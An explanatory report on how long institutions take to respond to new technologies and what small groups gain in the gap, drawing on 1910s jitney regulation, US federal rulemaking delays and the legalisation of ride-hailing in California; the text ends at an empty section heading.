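# The gap between a technology's spread and the institutional response, and what small groups gain from it

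## What is the gap between a technology's spread and the institutional response?

New technologies often reach individuals and small firms before legislators, regulators, courts or private companies have decided what people may do with them. In the meantime, early users can do things that later rules forbid, license or make too expensive. This gap long predates software, though people now raise it mostly in that context. One of the better documented American cases is the jitney, cheap shared transport that flourished between 1914 and 1918.

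A jitney was a private car whose owner sold rides along a streetcar route, usually for five cents ("jitney" was slang for a nickel). Crumpley (1983), in *An Overview of Jitney Operations in Los Angeles*, traces the trade to 1 July 1914, when L. P. Draper of Los Angeles drove a passenger a short distance in his Ford Model T and charged him a nickel. Few people copied Draper until the outbreak of the First World War brought a recession and car owners needed the money. Drivers parked at streetcar stops in the rush hour, filled their cars with waiting passengers and drove non-stop downtown. By the end of 1914 Los Angeles had 800 jitneys, according to Slater (1997), in *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars*. Other cities had almost none until January 1915. Kansas City then went from no jitneys to 200 in two weeks, with nearly 25,000 passengers a day, according to the historian Carlos Schwantes,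 quoted in Gizmodo.

The number of jitneys nationwide peaked at 62,000 in 1915, according to Slater, who takes the figure from the standard study, Eckert and Hilton's *The Jitneys* (1972). Davis's *Competition's Moment* (1989) gives the same number and places the peak in late June. Cities then began to license and restrict the trade, and the count fell to 39,000 by January 1916 and later to 6,000. Slater dates the 6,000 figure to the end of 1916, but his source is a trade-journal article from October 1918, and Pacific Standard's *What Uber, Lyft and Sidecar Can Learn From the Jitney Cars* also dates a national cut of up to 90 percent to 1918, so the later date looks safer. None of these numbers comes from a census. The magazine *The Motor Bus* estimated that there were 24,000 jitneys in 1916 by counting its subscribers and assuming an equal number of non-subscribers.

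### Four dates and a subtraction

Asking how long the institutions took requires a decision about when to start the clock and when to stop it. Four dates matter.

- The first demonstration is the moment when someone shows that the new use works.
- The availability date is when a small group can first use the technology at a price and skill level within its reach.
- The first response is the first binding rule, enforcement act or private restriction aimed at the new use.
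- The effective response is the point at which enforcement, licensing or defence measurably changes what users of the technology can do.

The window is the time during which small groups could act and nothing much stopped them:

window = effective response − availability date

The first demonstration of jitney service came well before Draper. Saltzman and Solomon's *Jitney Operations in the United States* describes shared touring cars running between western cities by 1910. By 1911, an operator who ran cars between San Diego and Los Angeles was also sending a five-passenger Ford along a downtown trolley line to pick up people bound for the suburbs. Regulators and railroads ignored these services at first because they resembled motorized stagecoaches.

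The date of availability is harder to pin down. In *A Question of Progress and Welfare*, Chambliss attributes the jitney business to lower car prices, limited regulation and consumer demand, and car prices fell gradually. Ford sold the Model T for $850 in 1908 and $269 in 1923. Draper's ride is a reasonable marker because it shows an ordinary owner giving a jitney ride in his own car, but it sets only the latest possible date, since he could perhaps have done the same a year or two earlier.

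The date of the first binding rule in Los Angeles is also uncertain. The city council adopted an ordinance on 27 February, evidently in 1915, after months of discussion. According to the newspaper report *Los Angeles Passes Jitney Ordinance*, it required a $5,000 indemnity bond and forbade drivers to stray more than three blocks from their advertised routes. The streetcar side thought the bond too low, the drivers objected to having one at all, and both prepared to take the matter to a referendum, which could have undone the ordinance. The Saturday Evening Post's *Will Uber Share the Jitney’s Fate?* (2015) lists more terms for a Los Angeles ordinance with the same three-block limit, including a licence, insurance and a driving test. Other cities had binding rules by April 1915, some nine months after Draper's ride.

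The effective response has two defensible dates. Nationally, the number of jitneys first shows a fall in the count of January 1916. In Los Angeles, voters passed a restrictive ordinance on 5 June 1917, by 52,449 to 42,578, and within a year the city had no jitneys left. The length of the gap also varies considerably with the start date chosen.

| Clock starts | Window to January 1916 (national count falls) | Window to June 1917 (Los Angeles ordinance) |
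|---|---|---|
| Karl Benz patents his petrol car, January 1886 | about 30 years | about 31 years |
| Shared Ford service in Los Angeles, by 1911 | about 5 years | about 6 years |
| Draper's ride, 1 July 1914 | 18 months | 35 months |

The top row makes the cities look very slow because it starts from the invention, and for most of those years they had nothing to respond to. A council in 1905 could not sensibly have licensed a trade that nobody was in. Starting that early combines the time engineers and manufacturers needed to make a thing cheap with the time institutions needed to deal with it, and only the second is a measure of institutions. An availability date set too late, say at the national peak in 1915, would make the same councils look quick.

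Under the definition above, the window closes at the first measurable change, partly because many responses never abolish anything. Atlantic City responded effectively by regulating its jitneys rather than banning them. When Crumpley wrote, the city set the fare and the route and capped the number of licences. If the window stayed open until the trade was nearly gone, the national one would last 51 months, to about October 1918.

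Regulation may have caused only part of the jitney's decline. Slater thinks local rules, especially the bond requirements, ended jitney service in most places. Crumpley agrees that by 1917 the new requirements had made a jitney cost more to run than it earned. Saltzman and Solomon describe several causes, including inexperienced drivers, shortages of parts and fuel, and harassment from the streetcar companies. Many owners had forgotten to allow for depreciation and could not replace their Fords when they wore out. Jitneys also returned in large numbers in the 1930s, when unemployment rose again, which suggests that the job market affected how many people drove them. Some of the decline by January 1916 would therefore probably have happened anyway, and 18 months may overstate how fast the law worked. The Los Angeles figure is easier to attribute to the law, because jitneys there were still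 a serious threat to the streetcars early in 1917 and disappeared soon after a specific vote.

### Kinds of response

Institutions can respond to a new technology without passing new laws, because existing ones may already apply. Before starting his business, Draper confirmed that city ordinances allowed it as long as he held a chauffeur's licence. The ordinances might as easily have prohibited it. Applying existing law is the fastest response, since no one has to draft or vote on anything, but the law may fit the new use badly.

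A new rule takes longer to make but can be aimed more precisely. The jitney ordinances that Slater lists required minimum daily hours, fixed routes or full stops at every intersection, or set a speed limit of ten miles an hour. Some cities let only jitneys with odd-numbered licence plates run on certain days, or made jitneys carry municipal employees free. A few of these terms had an obvious safety purpose, but others are difficult to explain except as ways of making the business not worth running. A new rule may also need permission from a higher level of government. Wilkes-Barre passed its ordinance only after Pennsylvania's legislature gave cities the right to regulate vehicles of this kind by an act of 1 June 1915.

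That ordinance shows something close to a gatekeeper's restriction. A gatekeeper is a private body whose permission an activity needs, such as a platform, an app store, a bank or a payment firm. In a court opinion on the case, Justice Potter describes a requirement that the owner keep a $2,500 bond in force, which could come from an authorised surety company. A driver who chose a surety bond needed a private company to accept him as well as a permit from the city. The example is imperfect because the city created the requirement, whereas modern gatekeepers often act on their own initiative.

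Rules change behaviour only when they are enforced. In the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals case *Ex parte Bogle* (1915), both sides agreed that the police chief had held Bogle in custody solely for driving a five-passenger Ford as a jitney without the licence his city required. Los Angeles, by contrast, had few rules at first and rarely enforced them. In Jersey City, Mayor Frank Hague was powerful enough to stop the street railway company from getting anti-jitney ordinances passed or enforced, and dozens of one- and two-vehicle bus operators were still working in the county half a century later. Crumpley reports that jitneys were running in 1983 in Chicago, Pittsburgh and other cities that had outlawed them many years before.

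Seattle went through most of these in turn. According to MyNorthwest, drivers formed a union in 1915 or 1916 to fight the city's first attempt to require permits. In July 1917 the company that owned most of the streetcars persuaded a judge to ban jitneys. A week later the streetcar operators went on strike, and the jitneys kept running. When the strike ended in August, the court let them continue, but only on streets without streetcar tracks. In June 1920 a judge rejected the drivers' lawsuit and upheld the city's regulations. Dating Seattle's response by its first permit rule would miss the restriction to trackless streets, which took away the drivers' best customers.

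### What counts as small

This report focuses on windows open to small groups. A small group is a person or organisation with few people and little money relative to the effect it seeks. Both headcount and money are necessary measures, because a single figure for "size" hides the difference between them.

The jitney trade was small by both measures. Crumpley writes that anyone with a car who could afford petrol was in business. Davis argues that the economics kept the trade small, because a jitney earns enough to support an owner-driver but not enough to attract corporate capital. The companies on the other side had rails, cables and power equipment. The Saturday Evening Post described the Los Angeles street railway as a $25 million concern.

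The regulations burdened jitney operators financially. The *Ogden Standard Examiner*'s *Jitneys Are Taken out of Service* (1915) reported that a firm in Ogden, Utah, took its five jitneys off the streets in April 1915 because a new city ordinance would have required a $25,000 bond. The bond did not limit how many people the firm could employ, so with a rich backer it could have kept the same five cars running. Slater puts the cost of liability bonds at 25 to 50 percent of a jitney's net earnings, which a full-time driver might just be able to afford but a part-timer could not. A study that compared firms only by the number of people in them would group a backed firm with an unbacked one and could not explain why only one survived.

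The opposite mistake is to treat many independent drivers as one large group. Los Angeles had 1,800 jitneys carrying 150,000 riders a day in 1915, according to PBS SoCal's *Free the Jitney!* (a contemporary estimate put ridership lower, at a little over 60,000). Their combined effect was large, but it came from many small groups, with each owner deciding independently whether to drive that day. A company with a dozen employees and a billion dollars of investors' money is different because it is small only in its number of people.

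### Where the idea comes from

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the general problem its first well-known name, "cultural lag", in *Social Change* (1922). The term refers to the period of maladjustment when one part of a culture, usually its tools and machines, has changed and the laws and customs that depend on it have not yet adapted. His main example was industrial accidents, which injured American workers for decades before the states passed compensation laws.

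The Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody can foresee its harms, and hard to control once the harms are plain, because people and firms have come to depend on it. Only half of this fits the jitneys. Cities acted after the trade had spread across the country and still suppressed most of it, because an owner forced out of business kept a usable car, while the expensive, entrenched investment was in streetcars. Cities were worse at foreseeing the effects of suppression. Davis argues that it cost public transport its one fast and flexible alternative to the private car, and Slater points to New Jersey, which let motor buses compete and by 1922 had 27 percent of the nation's buses with 3 percent of its population. Both writers are advocates, and Davis himself concedes that Eckert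 and Hilton never systematically proved their similar claim. Even when a response is effective, the length of the gap before it does not show whether the response was a good one.

The claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it is now commonly called the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert edited a volume on it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Cultural lag requires only that the law arrive late, whereas the pacing problem concerns relative speed. Its stronger form holds that the gap is widening, which no single case can establish. One early measurement comes from the jitneys, which filled Kansas City's streets in two weeks, while the national count did not show a fall until the following January.

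## Why do institutions respond late?

Los Angeles took almost three years to pass the ordinance that ended its jitney trade, even though anyone waiting for a streetcar could see the jitneys. Before a rule changes what people do, officials have to notice the new use, settle who has authority over it, gather evidence, draft the rule, get it passed, defend it in court and enforce it. Each step adds to the delay, and a person trying a new technology can usually skip them all.

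### The stages of a response

Officials often notice a problem because of an accident. The US Bureau of Mines typically proposed three or four rules a year until an explosion at the Farmington mine killed 78 coal miners in 1968. Congress passed a mine safety act in 1969, and the bureau proposed 44 rules in the next three years. The act most likely explains the increase, according to *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012).

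Regular inspection can give earlier warning of hazards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that inspectors visit every American mine at least twice a year, and that officials say the inspectors' knowledge helps them write standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose standards cover more than eight million worksites, has to rely on time-consuming site visits to learn about hazards. A new technology with many small users is probably even harder to observe, because no agency has a list of places to visit.

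Even when officials know about a new use, they may not agree on whose job it is to deal with it. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, note that the division of powers between federal, state and local governments can depend on assumptions about technologies and kinds of business. Self-driving cars, for example, unsettle the split between federal and state control of vehicle safety. Responsibility can change even in an old industry, as when mine safety moved from the Bureau of Mines to a new agency in 1973 and to the Department of Labor in 1977.

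A US federal agency normally makes a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting public comments and then publishing a final version. The final rule must generally wait at least 30 days before taking effect, or 60 if it has major economic effects (GAO, *Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). Much of the work comes before the proposal. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), Pierce blames the courts, which reject proposals that do not adequately foreshadow the final rule. An agency therefore needs a nearly finished rule, with supporting evidence, before it invites comments.

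The White House also reviews important rules, typically for about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Some reviews take far longer: the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* mentions a worker-safety rule that spent three years under review. Both institutes are free-market think tanks. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) lists two other sources of delay for which it had no data: White House involvement before the formal process begins, and the time agencies spend preparing to defend themselves.

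Agencies can move faster in an emergency. If they have good cause, they may publish a final rule without proposing it first. GAO found that agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 55 were related to Covid-19, and outside the pandemic years agencies issued only two to ten a year. OSHA can also set its own emergency standards, but GAO reported in 2012 that OSHA had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence difficult to compile. Agencies would struggle to use either route for a technology whose harms are still uncertain.

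Enforcement then depends on whether officials can reach the people the rule covers. Biber and colleagues compare a 500-room hotel, whose full-time staff can meet the fire inspector, with a homeowner who rents out a spare bedroom ten days a year and works during office hours. Even if everyone agrees that both kinds of room need a safe exit, thousands of spare bedrooms are harder to check than one hotel.

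### How long rules take

Published estimates of how long US federal rules take range from months to more than seven years, largely because researchers start counting at different points and study different rules. Pierce relies on work by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, who measured the time before and after the proposal for 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. An earlier GAO review covered 16 case-study rules at several agencies. In *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, the advocacy group Public Citizen used the government's twice-yearly agenda of regulations to time "economically significant" rules, roughly those with the largest effects on the economy.

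| Rules studied | What the clock covers | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, proposed 1950–1975 | Proposal to final rule | About 80% within 200 days and 90% within a year | Yackee and Yackee |
| Interior Department, proposed 1976–1990 | Proposal to final rule | About 40% within 200 days, 65% within a year and 90% within two years | Yackee and Yackee |
| 90 EPA rulemakings | Work before and after the proposal | Average of 4 years before and 1.5 years after | Pierce |
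| 16 case-study rules | Whole rulemaking | Average of about 4 years, range of about 1 to nearly 14 | GAO |
| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Development and issue | Average of more than 7 years, range of 15 months to 19 years | GAO |
| Economically significant rules | Whole rulemaking | Average of 2.4 years, but 3.4 for those finished in 2015 | Public Citizen |

The EPA figures explain much of the disagreement. A researcher who measured from the proposal would miss almost three-quarters of the time those rules took. Many of the rules also kept changing for years after the final version, as the agency dealt with lawsuits and requests to reconsider. None of the figures include the years a problem existed before the agency took it up.

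In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council of member governments must then agree on a text. The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012, the EU adopted it in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018, more than six years after the proposal. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, moved faster. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, the EU adopted it in October 2022, and it applied in full from February 2024. Two prominent laws are too few to establish an average, but they show a delay that the American figures mostly leave out, which is the time firms get to prepare after a law is adopted. Firms had 25 months for the first law and 16 for the second.

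### Has rulemaking slowed?

Many American legal scholars believe that federal rulemaking has "ossified". Thomas McGarity gave the best-known account in 1992. On this view, checks added by the courts, the White House and Congress, mostly since the 1970s, have led agencies to spend years on important rules or abandon them.

Yackee and Yackee tested the ossification claim on more than 2,700 rules from the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife. They compared rules proposed before and after the end of 1975, when ossification had supposedly set in. The later rules were slower, and the share finished within 200 days fell by half. But the department proposed over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period and still finished 88 percent of them, compared with 89 percent before. Fewer than one in a hundred took five years. Some of the added time went into explaining decisions,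 and the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification as a serious or widespread problem was mixed and fairly weak.

Pierce replied that they had tested the wrong claim. Nobody, he wrote, thinks that routine rules are ossified. The problem affects controversial rules with high stakes, of which there are only about a hundred a year. He also objected to the dividing line, since courts had begun to burden agencies well before 1975 and the Supreme Court removed some of those burdens in 1973 and 1978. As an example of what agencies could do without such burdens, he cited the board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. No court could review its decisions, and within five years it had taken the steps needed to make explosions less common. (Those five years, of course,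 begin when Congress acted and not when boilers began to explode.)

The Interior data support Pierce's distinction between routine and controversial rules. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60 percent of its endangered species rules, which are often politically charged. But Pierce goes too far when he uses the EPA study to suggest that most of the Interior rules really took six to eight years. By his own argument, most of them were routine and would not have needed the EPA's four years of preparation.

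Wider studies mostly find less delay than the ossification thesis implies. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, though the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. A review on the law site Jotwell cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and the time a rule took. Public Citizen's figures, however, show a rise in delay, with economically significant rules taking 3.8 years in 2016. *A Race for the Regs*, using data from 1997 to 2014, shows that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Control was divided in 2015 and 2016, so politics may explain as much of the rise as procedure does.

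A rule that restrains a popular new technology is likely to be controversial, so it will probably take closer to the EPA's five and a half years than the Interior Department's 200 days, whether or not rulemaking as a whole has slowed.

### Avoidance and unforeseen uses

Institutions can also fall behind after they have acted, because people adapt to the new rule. The economist Edward Kane called this a "regulatory dialectic", borrowing Hegel's terms. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane, 2011), the rule is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis, which then becomes the next thesis.

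In the 1970s, federal rules capped the interest that American banks could pay savers. When inflation pushed market rates above the cap, money-market funds, which were not banks, offered savers a better return. Banks lost deposits and looked for ways around the cap, and in 1980 Congress voted to phase it out.

In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) explained why firms that avoid regulation get ahead of their regulators. He assumed that technology and markets were changing ever faster and that people were increasingly unsure how fast they would change next. Because firms adapt to such conditions better than regulators do, he argued, firms responded sooner as change sped up, while regulators responded later.

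The stages of rulemaking may be one reason for the difference. A bank can launch a new kind of account on its own judgement, keep the profit if customers like it and withdraw it if they do not. Greater uncertainty adds to what a regulator must prove before it can act, even as it gives the bank more things to try. Kane's account is a hypothesis about one heavily regulated industry during high inflation, so it does not establish that firms always adapt faster than regulators. Small groups may lack a bank's lawyers, but they often start outside the rule altogether, as the money-market funds did.

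Biber and colleagues separate deliberate avoidance from cases in which the law simply did not foresee a business. They use the term "policy disruption" for a mismatch between the way a regulatory system is organised and the way an innovative business works, and they give four types:

- **End-runs** exploit ambiguous laws.
- **Exemptions** use loopholes that the law expressly contains.
- **Gaps** are businesses to which the existing rules do not apply.
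- **Solutions** are businesses that solve a problem the rules were meant to address.

Rules written for an older business can also keep out a useful new one. Few homeowners will seek outside financing for rooftop solar panels if the state utility commission must first approve each contract. Jitneys seem the closest example of a gap in the rules, since nobody had written the existing ordinances with them in mind.

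How quickly officials can respond depends partly on whether the law contains an express exemption or a gap. They can close an exemption by deleting it, if they have the votes. With a gap, they must first decide what to regulate. Biber and colleagues list four options: block the business, let it operate free of the old rules, apply the old rules as well as possible, or write new ones. Only the last requires a new regulatory structure, but it may be the only one that fits. By default, they prefer rules that don't favour any particular form of business, partly because such rules should need rewriting less often.

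### When waiting makes sense

Delay can also be a reasonable choice. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, compares a regulator's position to a real option, which in finance is the right but not the obligation to do something later. Waiting has value because the regulator can still act when it knows more.

Suppose a new use of a technology is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and officials will know which after watching it for a year. Over five years, allowing a harmful use would cost the public $10 million a year, while banning a harmless one would forfeit benefits worth $8 million a year.

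- A permanent ban now has an expected cost of 0.5 × 5 × $8 million = $20 million.
- Waiting a year, then banning the use only if it proves harmful, has an expected cost of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million.

The $15 million difference is the value of being able to wait, and it depends on the ban being hard to undo. If officials could lift the ban after a year, having learned as much as they would have without it, an early ban would cost only 0.5 × $8 million = $4 million and would be slightly better than waiting. Slow rulemaking therefore strengthens the case for waiting, because an agency generally has to go through the same procedure to repeal a rule. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that premature rules may lock in early designs of a technology, discourage experiments and protect established firms, which are better placed to influence the drafting.

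The argument for waiting depends on officials still being able to act a year later. By then the new use may have customers, investors and workers who will fight to keep it, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Even the short-lived jitneys of Los Angeles had the support of 45 percent of voters in 1917. In the example above, let *s* be the chance that a ban on a harmful use can still pass after the wait. The expected cost of waiting is then $25 million − *s* × $20 million, which is higher than the cost of an immediate ban if *s* is below one in four.

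Rinehart's comparison also works best when a regulator can act soon after deciding to. If an agency watches for a year and then takes four more to write a rule, the total delay is five years. Gathering evidence and starting a draft early, without committing to a rule, would shorten that delay and keep most of the benefit of waiting.

### Law that already applies

Some scholars reject the premise that law arrives late. Dickinson argues that the general law on injuries, contracts, property and crime long predates current technologies and applies to each new one from the start, so that fraud committed with a new tool is still legally fraud. The science and technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff has also criticised the idea of a "law lag", arguing that law helps to shape technologies rather than merely following them.

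When general law already covers a problem, institutions can act without waiting to draft and pass a new rule, and often without arguing over authority. In 2009, OSHA cited a large retailer after holiday crowds crushed a worker to death. It did not need a standard on crowds because employers already had a general duty to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards.

But OSHA acted only after the death. Under general law, somebody still has to notice the harm, gather evidence, bring a case and enforce the result. The outcome may also be hard to predict. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), separates several problems that people tend to treat as a single lag: a new activity may need its own rule, courts may be unsure how an old rule applies to it, and the old rule may cover too much or too little, or have lost its purpose. General law cannot supply a missing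 rule, and uncertainty about how old rules apply lasts until courts have decided enough cases.

A law can apply from the first day without restricting anything that day, as Draper found with his chauffeur's licence. Liability is also weakest against people with little money. A careless jitney driver was already liable for the injuries he caused, but a passenger gained little by suing a man whose main asset was a used Ford. The new ordinances required bonds, which ensured that there would be money to collect.

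## What did ride-hailing companies gain before the rules arrived?

California law already covered paid rides when Uber, Lyft and Sidecar began selling them in San Francisco. Regulators ordered all three companies to stop, but none did. In September 2013 the state created separate rules for them, which did not limit how many cars they could put on the road.

Uber, Sidecar and Lyft all ran ride-hailing services, in which a passenger uses a phone app to summon a car and pay for the trip. Uber started with licensed limousines. Sidecar and Lyft let people without a commercial licence carry strangers in their own cars, much as jitney drivers had done a century earlier.

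### From launch to legalisation

The idea of ride-hailing was older than the companies. Sunil Paul, who later co-founded Sidecar, applied in 2000 for a patent on arranging transport over a data network (Flores Dewey and Rayle, 2016, *How Ridesourcing went from ‘Rogue’ to Mainstream in San Francisco*). He could not raise money for it, and the phone systems of the time took about 45 minutes to find a ride. By 2008 and 2009, local taxi companies had working booking apps. A small group could perhaps have started a ride-hailing service then, so the companies' launch dates show only the latest date by which the technology was available.

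UberCab, as Uber first called itself, launched in July 2010 with ten drivers. On 19 October the city's transport agency, which regulates taxis, ordered it to stop, and the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousines, did the same a day later. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Flores Dewey and Rayle found no evidence that the commission enforced its order. The commission's case was weak because the cars had limousine licences and passengers booked them in advance, if only by a few minutes.

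Sidecar began testing its app in February 2012 and opened to the public in June. Lyft started its tests in May. Executives at both companies had read the rules and concluded that no existing permit suited a business built on part-time drivers. The city capped the number of taxis through permits called medallions, and the licensing requirements for limousines would have put off anyone who drove only a few hours a week.

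They therefore claimed California's carpool exemption, which covered work-related trips that were incidental to the driver's own journey and not mainly for profit. Sidecar made passengers enter a destination so that it could claim the driver was already heading that way, and both companies asked for "donations" instead of fares. In Biber and colleagues' terms, this was an attempt to exploit an exemption, although the regulators thought the companies plainly did not qualify.

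At first, Uber wanted the state to stop its rivals. Its executives visited the commission in June 2012, asked it to shut Lyft down and warned that Uber would otherwise compete on the same terms. In July Uber added a cheaper option, UberX, which it later opened to unlicensed drivers in private cars.

On 23 August the commission's enforcement division ordered Sidecar and Lyft to stop, and warned of fines of up to $5,000, three months in jail, or both, for each day they continued. Lyft's app appeared in Apple's store five days later. In November the division issued $20,000 citations to Uber, Lyft and Sidecar for offences including lacking proof of insurance and failing to enrol drivers in drug testing. Sidecar's fine equalled 0.2 percent of the $10 million it had raised the month before.

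The citations did get the companies to negotiate. On 20 December the commission began writing rules, and in late January 2013 the enforcement division settled with all three. The companies agreed to show proof of insurance and to check drivers' motoring and criminal records. In return the division suspended its orders and cancelled the fines. The commission adopted permanent rules on 19 September.

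The first response came two months after Sidecar's public launch, the settlements after seven months and the permanent rules after 15. The settlements are probably the effective response, since they were the first step that changed how the companies worked, but the size of that change is hard to judge without a count of the drivers the new checks turned away. Measured from UberCab's launch instead, the settlements and permanent rules took almost two years longer, but the first response did not, because UberCab received its own orders within three months.

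### What the rules required

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) created a legal category, the "transportation network company", for firms that use an app to connect passengers with people driving their own cars. Each company needed a permit, but its drivers did not. The main conditions were:

- liability insurance of at least $1 million per incident while a driver was providing the service
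- a criminal background check that excluded anyone convicted in the past seven years of offences such as drunk driving, fraud or violence
- a check of each driver's motoring record at the start and every three months afterwards
- driver training and a 19-point vehicle inspection
- no picking up passengers who hailed a car in the street
- yearly reports on where drivers had accepted and refused rides
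- a fee of one-third of one percent of revenue

The commission did not limit fares or the number of cars. It also made the company pay for insurance, whereas the jitney ordinances had made each owner pay for a bond. A person could therefore drive for a few hours a week without buying a commercial policy, as long as the company could afford to insure everyone.

The California Public Utilities Commission had to establish that it had authority over the companies before it could impose any rules. Uber argued that it made software and compared itself to Google, which had not become an electricity company by offering PowerMeter, a tool that showed households how much power they used. The commission replied that Google took no money from PowerMeter's users, while Uber collected the fare and kept a share. It also rejected the argument that riders' payments were "donations", citing its own 1965 decision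 that even free rides to a skating rink counted as paid transport because they brought the owner business.

After placing the companies under limousine law, the commission used its general powers to add a new category, as it had in 1997 for services that transport children, so it did not need a new statute. The process took nine months, which the commission's policy director estimated was about half the usual time, and was far quicker than the average for the EPA rules described earlier.

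The same legal reasoning could have supported a ban, but the commission said it wanted to protect safety without stifling services that people wanted. It accepted the argument of TransForm, a transport advocacy group, that shared rides might improve access to transport and reduce emissions. San Francisco's taxis were also unreliable. When researchers made 588 test calls for a 2001 study, only 237 cabs arrived.

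Politics mattered at least as much. Officials told Flores Dewey and Rayle that Mayor Ed Lee, who promoted San Francisco as a capital of innovation, had kept the city's transport agency from claiming authority over the new services. (Lee did not discuss it with them.) That left the matter to the state commission, whose president, Michael Peevey, had tried Uber and liked it. He moved the issue from the enforcement division to staff who favoured legalisation. The taxi industry was poorly placed to object, because a 1978 ballot measure had stopped the sale of medallions and spread them among individual drivers, who had little money for lobbying.

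The new rules left a gap in insurance coverage. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver waiting for a booking hit and killed a six-year-old girl. Uber's insurance met the commission's requirements but did not cover the accident, because there was no passenger in the car. In September 2014, the state legislature extended the insurance requirement to any time a driver had the app open. After Uber also resisted handing over its trip data, the commission fined it $7.3 million in July 2015.

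### Rides, cities and medallions

San Francisco's taxis made about 2.5 million trips a month in 2012 and 870,000 a month in 2014, a fall of 65 percent. Flores Dewey and Rayle also cite an estimate of 50,000 ride-hailing trips a day across the Bay Area, against 22,000 by taxi. These figures are not quite consistent, since 870,000 trips a month is about 29,000 a day in the city alone. But a 2014 city survey also found that more residents used ride-hailing than taxis at least once a month, 25 percent against 19 percent.

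By September 2013, when California's rules arrived, the ride-hailing companies had mainly gained customers, the confidence of investors and a legal model they could take to other states, many of which had yet to respond. By early 2013 Sidecar had reached only four cities beyond San Francisco, and Lyft added four in the first half of that year. By mid-2015 Uber had launched in 300 cities worldwide, Lyft in 60 and Sidecar in 10, and Uber was valued at about $50 billion. Much of this growth came after California's rules, so not all of it was a gain from the period before them.

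Medallion prices are one measure of what the incumbents lost. A medallion is valuable because the city limits how many taxis can compete for passengers, so its price reflects the extra income that buyers expect from that limit. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, puts the price of a New York medallion at about $1.3 million in 2014 and $250,000 two years later. If buyers wanted the same rate of return in both years, the income they expected from a medallion after costs fell by about four-fifths.

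Only part of this loss went to Uber. Some went to passengers, who had more cars to choose from and often paid less, and some to the new drivers. If buyers in 2014 were already paying too much, competition from the apps explains only part of the fall.

Small groups could also lose. In the summer of 2010, as UberCab was launching, San Francisco began a trial that let elderly and disabled medallion holders sell their medallions to other taxi drivers, who could finance the purchase with a low down payment. The trial led to 192 sales, so these buyers made a long-term investment that depended on taxis being scarce shortly before that scarcity ended.

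### Were these small groups?

Uber's two founders at first treated the company as a side project and hired a manager to run it. Lyft's policy director recalled that Lyft was very small when the commission issued its citations in 2012. Figures from Flores Dewey and Rayle show that the money grew much faster than the workforce.

| Date | Company | Money raised | People and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
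| October 2010 | Uber | $1.25 million | Ten drivers at launch in July, about 100 within several months |
| February 2011 | Uber | Another $11 million | Expansion to 16 more cities |
| October 2012 | Sidecar | $10 million | Four more cities by February 2013 |
| January 2013 | Lyft | $15 million | Four more cities in the first half of 2013 |
| April to June 2014 | Lyft and Uber | Not given for these months | 379 employees at Lyft and about 700 at Uber, in San Francisco only |
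| About mid-2015 | All three | Totals of $6.9 billion for Uber, $1 billion for Lyft and $35 million for Sidecar | 300, 60 and 10 cities |

In 2010 Uber had few employees and little money for a company that wanted to replace taxis, although it was never as poor as a jitney driver. Camp, one of its founders, had earlier co-founded a website that eBay bought for $75 million, and Paul had sold an email-filtering company for $370 million before he started Sidecar. By early 2013 the companies still employed relatively few people, but they had access to far more capital than an ordinary small business. The largest gains therefore went to firms that were no longer small financially.

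The drivers are a better match for the jitney owners. A study commissioned by Uber counted more than 160,000 active drivers in the United States at the end of 2014, who chose when to work. They too benefited from regulators' inaction, because they could earn money without a medallion or a limousine licence. Unlike the jitney owners, they depended on a company that set most of the terms.

Sidecar's history shows how much funding mattered once regulators allowed ride-hailing. It was the first of the three companies to take the legal risk of offering rides in private cars, and Uber was able to copy the service after watching what regulators did. All three received the same settlement and the same rules, but Sidecar raised only about half of one percent of what Uber did. Larger ride-hailing companies have an advantage because more drivers mean shorter waits, which attract more passengers and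 in turn more drivers. Uber could afford to cut its prices and recruit its rivals' drivers, and because the rules didn't cap the number of cars, it could expand as fast as its funding allowed. By 2015 Sidecar was shifting from passengers to package delivery, and it closed that year.

### Disregard, then separate rules

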